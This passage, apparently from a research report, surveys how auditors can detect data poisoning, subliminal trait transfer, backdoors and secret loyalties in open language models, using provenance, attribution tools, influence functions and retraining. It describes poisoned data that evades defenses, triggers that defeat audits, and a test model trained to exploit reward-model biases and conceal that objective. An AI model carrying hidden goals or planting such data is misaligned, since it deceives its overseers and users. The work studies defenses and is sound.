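Ye and colleagues' datasets have only about 150 examples each, the effects are often modest, and some disappear when the researchers train on the same data again. But a case from a commercial model suggests that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on a dataset about business skills. Nobody had planted anything in it, and Anthropic could read all of its own data, but it found after the release that the dataset had made the model more dishonest. It left that part of the training out of the next version.

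### A trait that passes through lists of numbers

Subliminal learning leaves even less evidence in the text than the business-skills case, where a careful reader might still have found something that explained the dishonesty. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who described it in July 2025, began with a "teacher" model that had a trait, such as a love of owls. They had it write something unrelated, such as continuations of lists of random numbers, and filtered out anything that could refer to the trait. Then they fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same starting model, on what remained. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named owls more often than a student trained on lists from a teacher without the trait.

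van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated this with 10,000 filtered lists for each trait and added politicians to the animals. With Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a French model. Naming a politician as a favorite is a long way from working secretly in his interest, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can also pass on a backdoor and a tendency to cheat on tasks that the model carries out by itself, though the effect is sensitive to the exact setup.

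Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a panda-loving teacher from the control lists, and it did barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.53. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A more powerful classifier might do better, but a person reading the lists could not tell them apart.

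Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical argument for why this happens, which depends on the teacher and the student sharing their starting weights. Call those weights θ₀, and suppose that a small amount of training moves the teacher to θ₀ + εd, where d is the direction of the change and ε is a small number. For an input x, the matrix J_x records how much each output of the model changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output on x then differs from the starting model's by about εJ_x d. The student starts at θ₀ and takes a training step that brings its outputs closer to the teacher's. If the training measures closeness by squared error, that step points in the direction

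s = ε · average over x of (J_xᵀ J_x d)

The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is

d · s = ε · average over x of |J_x d|²

A square cannot be negative, so whatever the inputs are, the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves toward it unless the inputs don't involve that direction at all. Even lists of numbers therefore pull the student toward everything the teacher learned, including its love of owls. If the student starts from different weights, its own matrix replaces one of the two in the formula, and the overlap can be positive, negative or zero. The argument covers only one small step and does not predict how strongly a trait will come through after thousands of steps.

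The experimental results are mostly consistent with it. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student trained on lists from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before training. The rate fell from 10.1% to 5.2% for dogs and from 8.4% to 2.6% for tigers.

Shared weights are not enough either. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is strongest when the addition is of medium size, disappears when training changes all the weights, and depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. They call subliminal learning a fragile and unstable way to transmit a behavior.

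A developer could not rely on that fragility. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning data that survived every data-level defense tested and worked on models other than the one that generated it.

### Pretraining is a different case

All of these experiments fine-tuned a finished model on a small dataset, and in the subliminal learning replications every example came from the teacher. The results may not carry over to real post-training, which mixes far more material together. For example, the Olmo 3 instruction data used in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) has 2.15 million conversations, so 10,000 examples would be less than 0.5% of it.

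These results are even less likely to carry over to pretraining. A pretraining run normally starts from fresh random weights that no teacher shares, so Cloud and colleagues' argument gives no reason to expect subliminal learning there. Teacher and student are much more likely to share starting weights later, when a developer trains a model on text that an earlier version of the same model wrote.

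Tice and colleagues tested whether pretraining data shapes behavior. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web data, and another got the same data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems chose harmful actions for one model and good actions for the other. The researchers then gave each model multiple-choice scenarios and counted how often it picked the harmful action. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the middle column but not those in the right column.

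| Pretraining data | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus harmful AI stories | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus good AI stories | 9% | 6% |

Here the content of the documents did predict the direction of the effect, which is what a data search relies on. The roughly 7 million documents added per model were also too many to miss. Pretraining evidence of this kind therefore supports the content check more than it undermines it.

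After identical post-training, the model trained on the harmful stories chose harmful actions less often than the one trained on ordinary data. Someone reading the data would probably not have predicted this. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar test on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Between pretraining and reasoning training, OpenAI's researchers trained the model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents. Harmful stories made the model behave worse on questions that resembled the stories, but that effect tended to disappear during reasoning training, and neither kind of story made a consistent difference in realistic chats or tasks. On some tests, the harmful stories led to better behavior.

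A model pretrained on clean data can still become misaligned through later fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that all four of Tice and colleagues' models developed emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that was best behaved beforehand. An auditor who has found nothing wrong in trillions of pretraining tokens still has to check the much smaller fine-tuning set.

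### Publishing how synthetic data was made

Much of the worry about harmless-looking data concerns text that models write. A developer can address part of it by publishing the text along with everything needed to regenerate it: the model that wrote it, the prompts, the random seeds and the filters. The lists in van der Weijden and colleagues' experiments look random, but publishing the system prompt would have exposed the trait at once, because it tells the teacher model in plain English which animal or politician to love.

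The auditor must also check that the published prompts produced the published text. Generating a similar dataset for comparison would not help, because lists written by a model with the trait look almost the same as lists written by a model without it. Only a word-for-word match is convincing, and that requires the same random choices and nearly identical arithmetic, which is hard to achieve on different hardware.

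An auditor cannot regenerate the data without the original model. Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4.1, which no longer existed by the time van der Weijden and colleagues tried to repeat them. Any synthetic data that depends on a company's online model could become impossible to regenerate for the same reason. Even an auditor who has the model cannot rule out a hidden trait by checking the prompts, because someone may have trained the trait into the teacher's weights. The auditor would then have to audit the teacher, and perhaps the model that wrote the teacher's training data.

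Knowing which teacher model generated the data is useful even when the data cannot be regenerated. Data from an earlier version of the model being audited deserves the closest look, because subliminal learning works best in that case. Data from an unrelated model is less worrying but still a risk, because the effects of Draganov and colleagues' poisoned data did transfer between models.

### Recording where the data came from

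Provenance is the record of where each piece of data came from and what happened to it before training. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from the research organization Forethought on defending against secret loyalties, recommends that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of everything a model trains on. It also suggests extra care with data generated midway through training, because a person with access to the half-trained model could use it to make harmless-looking data that steers the model. The company would train on such data only after checking its origin.

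A complete record makes it much harder for an employee or a hacker to slip in extra data. It helps people outside the company less, because they would need the company to publish the record and would then have to put the record itself through the lineage check.

Knowing where data came from also does not show what a model will learn from it. Anthropic presumably knew the origin of its business-skills dataset and was still surprised by what it taught. The provenance entry for a list of numbers and towns might likewise record only that a contractor wrote it. If the behavior turns up later, investigators can use the entry to find out whom to ask.

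### Testing the model as well as the data

Since neither reading the data nor tracing its origin reveals its effect, auditors can measure the effect by fine-tuning a copy of the base model on part of the data and comparing its behavior before and after. This requires open weights and open fine-tuning data. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), fine-tuning a model with 14 billion weights on one dataset took about 42 minutes on a single graphics processor. The researchers also tried to predict the result without training, which took about seven and a half minutes on the same model. In a test with a hidden preference for pandas, keyword and meaning-based searches of the data detected no risk. The prediction method estimated that a model with 32 billion weights would show the behavior 23.2% of the time, and the actual rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%. The method greatly underestimated the rate but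 still flagged the risk. A weights-only release doesn't allow this kind of test, because the auditor doesn't have the data.

The comparison works only if the auditor tests for the right behavior under the right conditions. One of Nief and colleagues' Qwen models named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without one. The eight behaviors that Domingues and colleagues measure include deception and dangerous advice, but not favoring a particular company.

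Forethought's note suggests that tests through ordinary conversation could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models, but Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits mostly failed. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records, checks on whole datasets and audits of the finished model. Their own audits sometimes revealed that an attack had taken place, but did worse when the behavior depended on a trigger. Comparing a model before and after each stage of training has the same weakness, because the two versions may behave alike if the auditor never uses the trigger.

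## Can a behavior be traced back to the data that caused it?

An auditor who has already seen the model do something odd knows what to look for. If a fully open model recommends the same little-known firm whenever someone asks it to compare construction companies, the auditor can take one of these recommendations and try to find the training documents that caused it.

### Matching a reply to the training text

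*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that partly traces the behavior of Ai2's models to their training data. It highlights the parts of a reply that appear word for word in the model's training data and shows the documents that contain them. The tool searches the data from every stage of training, which for the OLMo 2 model with 32 billion weights is 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

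The software works in five steps:

1. It finds every passage of the reply that occurs word for word in the training data, and drops any that sits inside a longer match. A passage cannot run past the end of a sentence or start in the middle of a word.
2. It keeps the passages that are least likely to match by chance. To estimate this, it multiplies together how common each token is in the training data, so long passages with rare words score lowest. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the reply.
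3. It fetches up to 10 documents for each passage, picking at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and also merges excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards documents for sharing words with a query, especially rare ones. The query here is the user's prompt together with the reply.

The first step is the hardest because a reply of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 possible passages. OLMoTrace avoids checking each one by using infini-gram's alphabetically sorted index. For each token, it finds where the text from that token to the end of the reply would fall in the index. The whole text is almost never there, but the entry that shares the longest opening with it must be directly before or after that position, so one lookup per token is enough. In a test on 98 conversations with replies averaging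 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds per reply.

In the construction example, OLMoTrace would help most if the reply repeated a slogan from the planted documents. The auditor would then have to search the full index for the rest, because the tool shows at most 10 documents per passage and an attacker may have planted 250. Many of the documents it shows are also irrelevant. In an evaluation by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o rated the top document relevant for 63% of the replies.

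### Why a match is not a cause

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of a reply. In one of their examples, the model links the Space Needle to the 1962 World's Fair in words that also appear in the training data. But a web corpus of this size probably makes the same connection in many other wordings, so a model trained without the matching documents would most likely still know it.

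A document can also cause a behavior without sharing any words with it. In an extreme case, student models learned to prefer owls from lists of numbers that never included the word "owl". Small changes in wording are a more common problem. In preliminary tests for *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed the variables in code snippets and then looked for the original source. OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, on a 100-point scale for how high the true source ranked. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share.

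Even a good match may not explain the part of a reply that an auditor cares about. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by the same 32-billion-weight model. Of the text that matched training data, 86% was in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. The decision is much shorter than the reasoning, which may account for much of the gap. Still, an auditor who wants to know why a model chose one bidder could easily find sources for its phrases but none for its choice.

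### What would change without a document

Training data attribution tries to measure cause directly, by estimating how the output would change if the developer had trained the model without a particular document. An exact answer requires a new training run for every document, or 332 million runs for Open-1B's mix. The check in *LoRIF* (2026) covered only 50 training examples on a small, old model, GPT-2 small, and still took 2,550 runs, because the researchers repeated everything with 50 random seeds to average out chance differences.

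Influence functions estimate the answer from the finished model. They come from statistics in the 1970s, and researchers adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use the standard formula. For a training document z and an odd output q, it is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, a list of how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. H is the Hessian, a table of how the average gradient over all the training data changes with each weight, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The ᵀ means multiplying the list on its left by the list on its right, entry by entry, and adding up the results.

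The formula assumes that training ends in a balance, where the pulls of all n documents on the weights cancel out. If z disappears, the weights shift by some amount Δ until the remaining pulls cancel again. For a small shift, this happens when

H Δ = ∇L(z) / n, so Δ = H⁻¹ ∇L(z) / n

Multiplying this shift by ∇L(q) gives the change in the loss on q, which is I(z, q) / n. A large positive score means that the odd output would be less likely if the model had been trained without z, so z probably contributed to it.

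For example, suppose a model has a single weight w that has to predict the values 2, 4 and 9, and the loss on each value z is ½(w − z)². The best w is their average, 5. H is 1 and the gradient for the value 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 would lower w by 4/3, to about 3.7. The new best w would actually be 3, the average of 2 and 4. The estimate is off because the 9 is a third of the data. With a million values, the error would be negligible.

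The formula has more serious problems with large language models. Developers usually stop training before the pulls balance, and in some directions the loss curves downward, so there may be no minimum for the weights to settle into. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the usual mathematical fixes make the formula measure something other than the effect of removing a document. H is also too large to compute, since a model with 7 billion weights would have an H with 49 quintillion entries. The approximation that needs the least computation leaves H out and compares gradients directly. TrackStar estimates H from the gradients, and K-FAC builds a compressed version of it for each layer.

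Removing one document at a time may also be the wrong way to test for poisoned data. Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 250 documents and failed with 100. Removing any one of the 250 would probably change almost nothing, but removing 150 would probably stop the backdoor from forming. Influence scores cannot describe this threshold because they estimate a group's effect by adding up the effects of its individual documents.

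### How accurate the estimates are

One common test compares attribution scores with real training runs on many random subsets of the data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 such runs, each on a random half. It adds up the scores of the documents in each half and checks whether the totals rank the 100 models correctly by their loss on a test text. A method can do well on this test and still be poor at picking out a few poisoned documents, because every random half contains a mix of all kinds of documents.

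Sindlinger and colleagues ran a test closer to an auditor's problem. They trained one model on data containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and another on the same data with every sentence they could find containing it removed. For the test questions that only the first model got right, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences came from the removed set. Their models resembled GPT-2 and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens.

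The best influence method did well on sentences such as "There are few cars", where up to 86% of its top ten results came from the removed set. The figure was 30% for reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", and at most 35% for facts. An ordinary BM25 word search got the reflexives completely right but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tests. These figures come from comparing the scores for a correct answer with those for a matching wrong one. An auditor with only one odd output may not have such a pair, and the correct answer alone was not enough for reflexives.

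The errors on facts were often understandable. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names in a fact, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Removing the sentences that supported these facts lowered the model's accuracy on them by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. The filter used to remove them may have missed some mentions, but the model may also have pieced some facts together from text that never states them, in which case no single document is the source.

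Attribution also gets harder when many documents teach the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. The TRAK method recovered about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50. EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Documents that imitated the wording of the test question without answering it reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. An attacker who uses 250 documents to plant one behavior creates the same kind of repetition, possibly more.

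Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, the usual loss is −log p. They replaced it with the negative log-odds, −log[p / (1 − p)], and the two gradients are related by

∇(usual loss) = (1 − p) · ∇(negative log-odds)

When the model is 99% sure of a token, the usual gradient is therefore only 1% as large as the other one. Tokens that state a well-learned fact add almost nothing to the score, and averaging over the rest of the document dilutes their contribution further. With the new loss, and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens, the methods recovered 35 to 72 percentage points more of the right documents. This is a big improvement, but every fact in that test had clear, written support. BM25 also did well there because the invented functions had unique names.

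Scale is another obstacle. Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens, and Sindlinger and colleagues scored samples of about 5 million sentences. An auditor could use a word search to collect candidates and compute influence scores only for those, but this would miss documents that share no words with the output.

### Tracing behavior to preference data

Tracing is more practical in post-training data, which is far smaller than pretraining data. Two studies tried it on Olmo's preference pairs. Each pair contains a preferred and a rejected reply to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to answer like the preferred one.

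In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a real flaw in OLMo 2 to its 378,341 preference pairs. The 7-billion-weight model normally refused harmful requests, but it sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The researchers measured the difference between the model's internal activity on a harmful reply and on a harmless one. They computed the same difference for the two replies in every preference pair, then ranked the pairs by how closely their differences pointed in the same direction as the first. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing time.

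Many of the highest-ranked pairs were mislabeled, with a compliant reply marked as better than a refusal. Twenty language models had written the replies and GPT-4o had graded them, and nobody had planted the errors. When Xiao and Aranguri retrained the model without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, the rate of harmful replies fell from 7.63% to 2.86%, whereas removing 30,000 random pairs lowered it only to 6.67%. Swapping the labels on the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs instead lowered it to 1.66%. This is strong evidence that the ranking identified real causes, though not all of them, since the rate before preference training was close to zero.

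Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, went further and tried to predict unwanted behavior before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, which has about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Ettinger and colleagues had built part of Dolci with a GPT model as the judge. The Goodfire team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They looked for features that were more active in the preferred replies and predicted that training would strengthen those concepts.

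Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that they trained on Olmo's data. The predictions closely matched what the model learned for concepts that run through the whole dataset (R² of 0.9, where 1 is perfect), but were less accurate for behaviors that depend on a particular kind of prompt (R² of 0.58). The researchers say each such kind of prompt often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably. In Dolci, 0.1% is about 260 pairs, close to the size of Souly and colleagues' successful attacks.

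The table shows four of the behaviors they found, with details from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*.

| Behavior that preference training strengthened | Result of trying to prevent it |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests, often presented as fiction | Improved, most consistently when the team changed the training reward |
| Giving invented web links on sensitive topics | Partly reduced |
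| Flattering users who ask nonsensical physics questions | No statistically reliable reduction |
| Writing fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish | No statistically reliable reduction |

An auditor benefits from looking at the data because it can reveal behaviors nobody would think to test for, such as the fish stories. But a trace can stop too early. The team filtered out the matching preference pairs, and training still strengthened the behavior somewhat. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the instruction data from an earlier stage of Olmo's training. An auditor with only the preference data could not have found that group.

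Ai2 (2026) lists the published material that Goodfire needed: the individual preferred and rejected replies, intermediate checkpoints, the training recipes and the evaluation suite. The replies let Goodfire connect a behavior to particular examples, and the checkpoints and recipes let it change one part of the training and compare the result with the official model.

Goodfire also deliberately poisoned some of the data so that the model mentioned goblins in about half of its replies, and reports that its method identified and fixed the problem. The experiment in the paper's main text is a narrower test, because the researchers had rewritten or replaced the examples for 5% of the prompts and built their detector from examples of the trait they had planted. Finding a few hundred poisoned pairs without knowing their effect would be much harder.

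### An audit of a model with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model to exploit biases in reward models, which score replies during reinforcement learning, and to conceal this. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* describes a public version based on Llama 3.3 70B, with the weights and training data available.

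The replicated model pursued its objective in situations that differed from its training, and it hid the objective from automated tests meant to provoke bad behavior. Simple black-box methods also failed to uncover the objective. The researchers found a clue in the model's internal activity, where a feature related to reinforcement learning became active when the model exploited the biases. An auditor needs the weights to see this. But the researchers recognized the feature as important because they already knew the objective. Someone without that knowledge would have to guess which of thousands of features mattered.

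Public test models like this one are useful for comparing what auditors learn from conversation, weights and data, but success on one may not carry over to another. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), researchers gave a small OLMo 2 model quirks, such as a fondness for Italian food, either as part of its regular preference training or in a separate round afterward. The training method strongly affected how easily interpretability tools could detect a quirk.

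### Behaviors that nobody has seen

The influence formula and OLMoTrace both start from a model output, so an auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has nothing unusual to trace. Correctly tracing a thousand ordinary answers to harmless documents would reveal nothing about the backdoor.

Xiao and Aranguri's method can find behaviors that nobody suspected, because it groups changes in the model's replies to a sample of real user prompts. However, it can find a backdoor only if the trigger is in the sample. Goodfire's method starts from the data and doesn't need a trigger, but a person has to look through the groups and recognize the one that matters.

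Attribution is also less reliable when the published data are incomplete. The software ranks only the documents it has, so some document always ranks first, even if the developer left out the ones that caused the behavior. If the auditor removes the top-ranked documents, retrains the model and still sees the behavior, the ranking may be wrong, or the cause may be in data the developer never published.

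## What does retraining from the published recipe show?

An auditor who suspects that the published data are incomplete can train a new model on them and see whether the odd behavior comes back. For the fully open model that keeps recommending one little-known construction firm, the auditor would check whether a new model trained from the same recipe also favors the firm. If it does, the cause is probably in the published material. If it doesn't, the developer may have used something it never published.

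The auditor compares the two models' behavior rather than their weights. Two runs of the same recipe usually produce different weights even without tampering, partly because chips round their arithmetic differently.

### What a match or a difference means

The table shows what an auditor should expect when testing for one particular behavior.

| How the released model came about | Released model has the behavior | Retrained model has it | Result |
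|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody planted it | no | no | match |
| The plant is in the published data or code | yes | usually yes | match |
| The plant is in data the developer left out | yes | no | difference |
| Someone altered the weights after training | yes | no | difference |

If a model retrained from the published recipe matches the released model, this suggests only that, for the behavior tested, the released model is what the recipe produces. Retraining is therefore a rough form of the lineage check. A match is not evidence that the model is safe, because it can occur whether or not the published data is poisoned. A dishonest developer can pass this test by publishing the poisoned data and trusting that nobody will recognize the poison.

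A difference is more informative, because the published material should not have produced it. It can still have an innocent cause, such as the developer forgetting to publish a small dataset or recording a setting wrongly. Poisoning with close to the minimum number of documents needed may also succeed in one run and fail in the next. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, so a model trained with 150 poisoned documents might pick up the backdoor with one random seed but not with another.

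Anyone who retrains also gets a model whose origin they know. A hospital that distrusts the developer could use the retrained model instead of the released one. It would no longer depend on how the developer made the released weights, but its model would still be trained on any poisoned examples in the published data.

### The auditor still needs the right test

Comparing a suspect model with a retrained one is only useful if the auditor's prompts bring out the planted behavior. Without the trigger, a backdoored model and its clean retrained copy will give similar answers. To detect a secret loyalty, the auditor still has to ask about the right company or politician, and comparison with a clean model would not have shown Lamerton and Roger's black-box auditors whom to ask about.

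The auditor could instead run both models on a very large set of prompts and study every disagreement, without deciding in advance what counts as suspicious. This works only if honest runs of the same recipe mostly agree with each other, and at least for small models, they do not.

### How much honest runs differ

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained the same small models over and over. They took Pythia's design in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and added nine new runs for each size. With the existing run for each size, that made 50 runs, ten per size. Every run used the same code, settings and text collection, and lasted exactly 143,000 steps. Only the random seed changed, which gave each run different starting weights and a different order and grouping of the documents.

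Models of the same size ended with similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests in all but two of the 50 runs. Both exceptions were models with 410 million weights whose training error spiked partway through and whose accuracy dropped suddenly, although nobody had changed the recipe.

Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

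κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and c is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Models trained with different seeds ended at about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, c is 0.25, so a κ of 0.5 means two models agree on 62.5% of the questions and disagree on about 375 out of 1,000. If a planted behavior changed five answers, nobody would find it by reading through the disagreements.

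These models are tiny by current standards and get many questions wrong. Larger models probably agree more often, since two models that both answer a question correctly will give the same answer. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because they lacked the computing power to train larger models.

Scores on several tests of gender bias varied widely between seeds, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models. An auditor should run a test several times on one model, with varied wording, before blaming the developer for a gap between two models.

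### Several retrained models as a baseline

With only one retrained model, an auditor cannot tell a planted behavior from ordinary variation. Several retrained models show how much the behavior varies when everyone follows the recipe. Suppose that three of them recommend the construction firm in 8%, 10% and 12% of comparisons. If such rates follow a bell curve, another model from the same recipe should land within this range 95% of the time:

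mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k)

In this formula, k is the number of retrained models and s is the standard deviation of their rates, which measures their spread. The multiplier t comes from standard statistical tables and grows quickly as k gets small. For the three models above, s is 2 percentage points and the range runs from about 0% to 20%. A released model that recommends the firm 30% of the time falls outside this range and needs explaining, while one that does so 15% of the time could easily have been trained by the published recipe.

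| Retrained models | Width of the range on each side of the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 × s |
| 3 | 5.0 × s |
| 5 | 3.0 × s |
| 10 | 2.4 × s |

Most of the benefit of retraining comes from the first five or so models. Training only two is nearly useless because they give a very poor estimate of the spread.

Assuming a bell curve is risky, though, because two of van der Wal and colleagues' ten largest models were outliers. At that rate, an auditor who trained three models would have roughly an even chance of getting at least one outlier, and one outlier can stretch the range until almost any released model fits inside it. The auditor can watch for spikes in the training error, but should decide which runs to discard before testing, to avoid discarding runs because they spoil the result.

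A cruder rule does not assume a bell curve. If the released model came from the same recipe as the k retrained ones, each of the k + 1 models is equally likely to show the behavior most often, so the released model would do so by chance with probability 1 / (k + 1). That probability is 25% with three retrained models and 5% with 19. Few organizations could pay for 19 pretraining runs of a large model, but 19 repeats of a short fine-tuning stage may be realistic.

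Even a result outside the range does not prove that there is a hidden plant. If 5% of models without a plant fall outside the range, and 80% of models with one do, such a result multiplies the odds of a plant by 16. An initial 1% chance of a plant would rise to about 14%, which is enough to justify asking the developer for its records but not to accuse it of anything. An auditor who tests 100 behaviors should also expect about five to fall outside the range by luck, and would have to repeat those tests on fresh models.

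### Changing the data to test a cause

Retraining can also show whether particular documents cause a behavior. The auditor removes or edits those documents, trains again and checks whether the behavior changes. Influence functions are meant to approximate the result of this experiment without retraining.

In *Pythia*, an early example on language models, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tested whether the balance of pronouns in the training text affects gender stereotypes in the model. They took Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights and resumed training from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end, which covers the last 7% of the run, or about 10,000 steps. They used the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion weights, they also did this over the last 21% of the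 run.

In one test, Biderman and colleagues gave each model a sentence that mentions two occupations and asked which pronoun fits one of them. A score of 1 means the model always picks the stereotypical pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias. Training on the edited text lowered the score at every model size, and the largest model went from favoring the stereotype to favoring its opposite. Bias also fell on another test, but those scores fluctuated during training, and they could not say whether the model or the test was responsible. The models' ability to predict the last word of a passage barely declined.

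The comparison is convincing because the edited run and the original have the same weights up to the checkpoint and the same documents after it. Biderman and colleagues point out that comparing two different datasets, or the same dataset in a different order, would have changed many other things along with the pronouns. An auditor therefore needs the data order as well as the data to run this kind of test cleanly.

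### Training from scratch on filtered data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing documents from a whole training run. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They wanted models that lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and used fairly harmless questions on virology and similar topics as a stand-in for that knowledge.

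The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens richer in instructions and science. One model was trained on all the text. For the others, a keyword filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a list of specialist biology words. The strictest version deleted every flagged document, removing 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of those in the later stage. Milder versions passed the flagged documents to a classifier and deleted only those it classified as being about dangerous topics. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

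To stop the models from scoring well without knowing the answers, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. In both versions, random guessing would score about 25%. The general score averages four ordinary tests of knowledge and language.

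| Filter in main stage / later stage | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords / keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords / keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier / keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier / keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

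The four filtered models used different filters, so they are not repeats of one recipe, but they give a rough check on whether the result was luck. All four scored well below the unfiltered model on biology and within 2.8 points of one another. However, the comparison includes only one unfiltered model. The ordinary tests also show how much a single score can vary. On one of them, the filtered models ranged from 47.3% to 54.1% and the unfiltered model scored 47.1%, although the filters were not designed to improve that score.

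The filtered models had also not learned the material, and teaching it to them took far more effort than undoing a safeguard added after training. After up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers, they still resisted learning it better than the alternatives did. Further training quickly removed safeguards added to the unfiltered model, even when the training text was unrelated encyclopedia text. The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt contained the information.

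EleutherAI says in *Deep Ignorance*, its blog post about the study, that some companies report filtering their data for safety, but none has given a precise measure of how the filtering affected its model's abilities. Outsiders cannot measure the effect from a weights-only release.

### Removing a wide slice of the data

An auditor can copy O'Brien and colleagues' design to test a suspicion without identifying each document responsible. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered out too much, and the general scores barely changed. Filtering the same share of Open-1B's mix, 8.4%, would remove about 28 million documents. If an auditor removes every document about the construction industry, retrains, and finds that the model no longer favors the firm, then the cause was somewhere in the removed documents, even if no monitor would have flagged any of them.

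To interpret a model retrained without certain documents, an auditor needs to compare it with one retrained on the full published data. If the behavior appears only in the model trained on the full data, the removed documents probably caused it. If it appears in both models, the cause is elsewhere in the published material. If it appears in neither, the auditor should suspect unpublished data or a later edit to the original model's weights.

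The auditor could then narrow the search by restoring only part of the removed documents in each run. Splitting them at random would be a mistake because, if there are 250 poisoned documents, each half will hold about 125, which may be too few to plant the behavior. The behavior might then disappear whichever half the auditor restores. Splitting by website or topic is more likely to keep the poisoned documents together.

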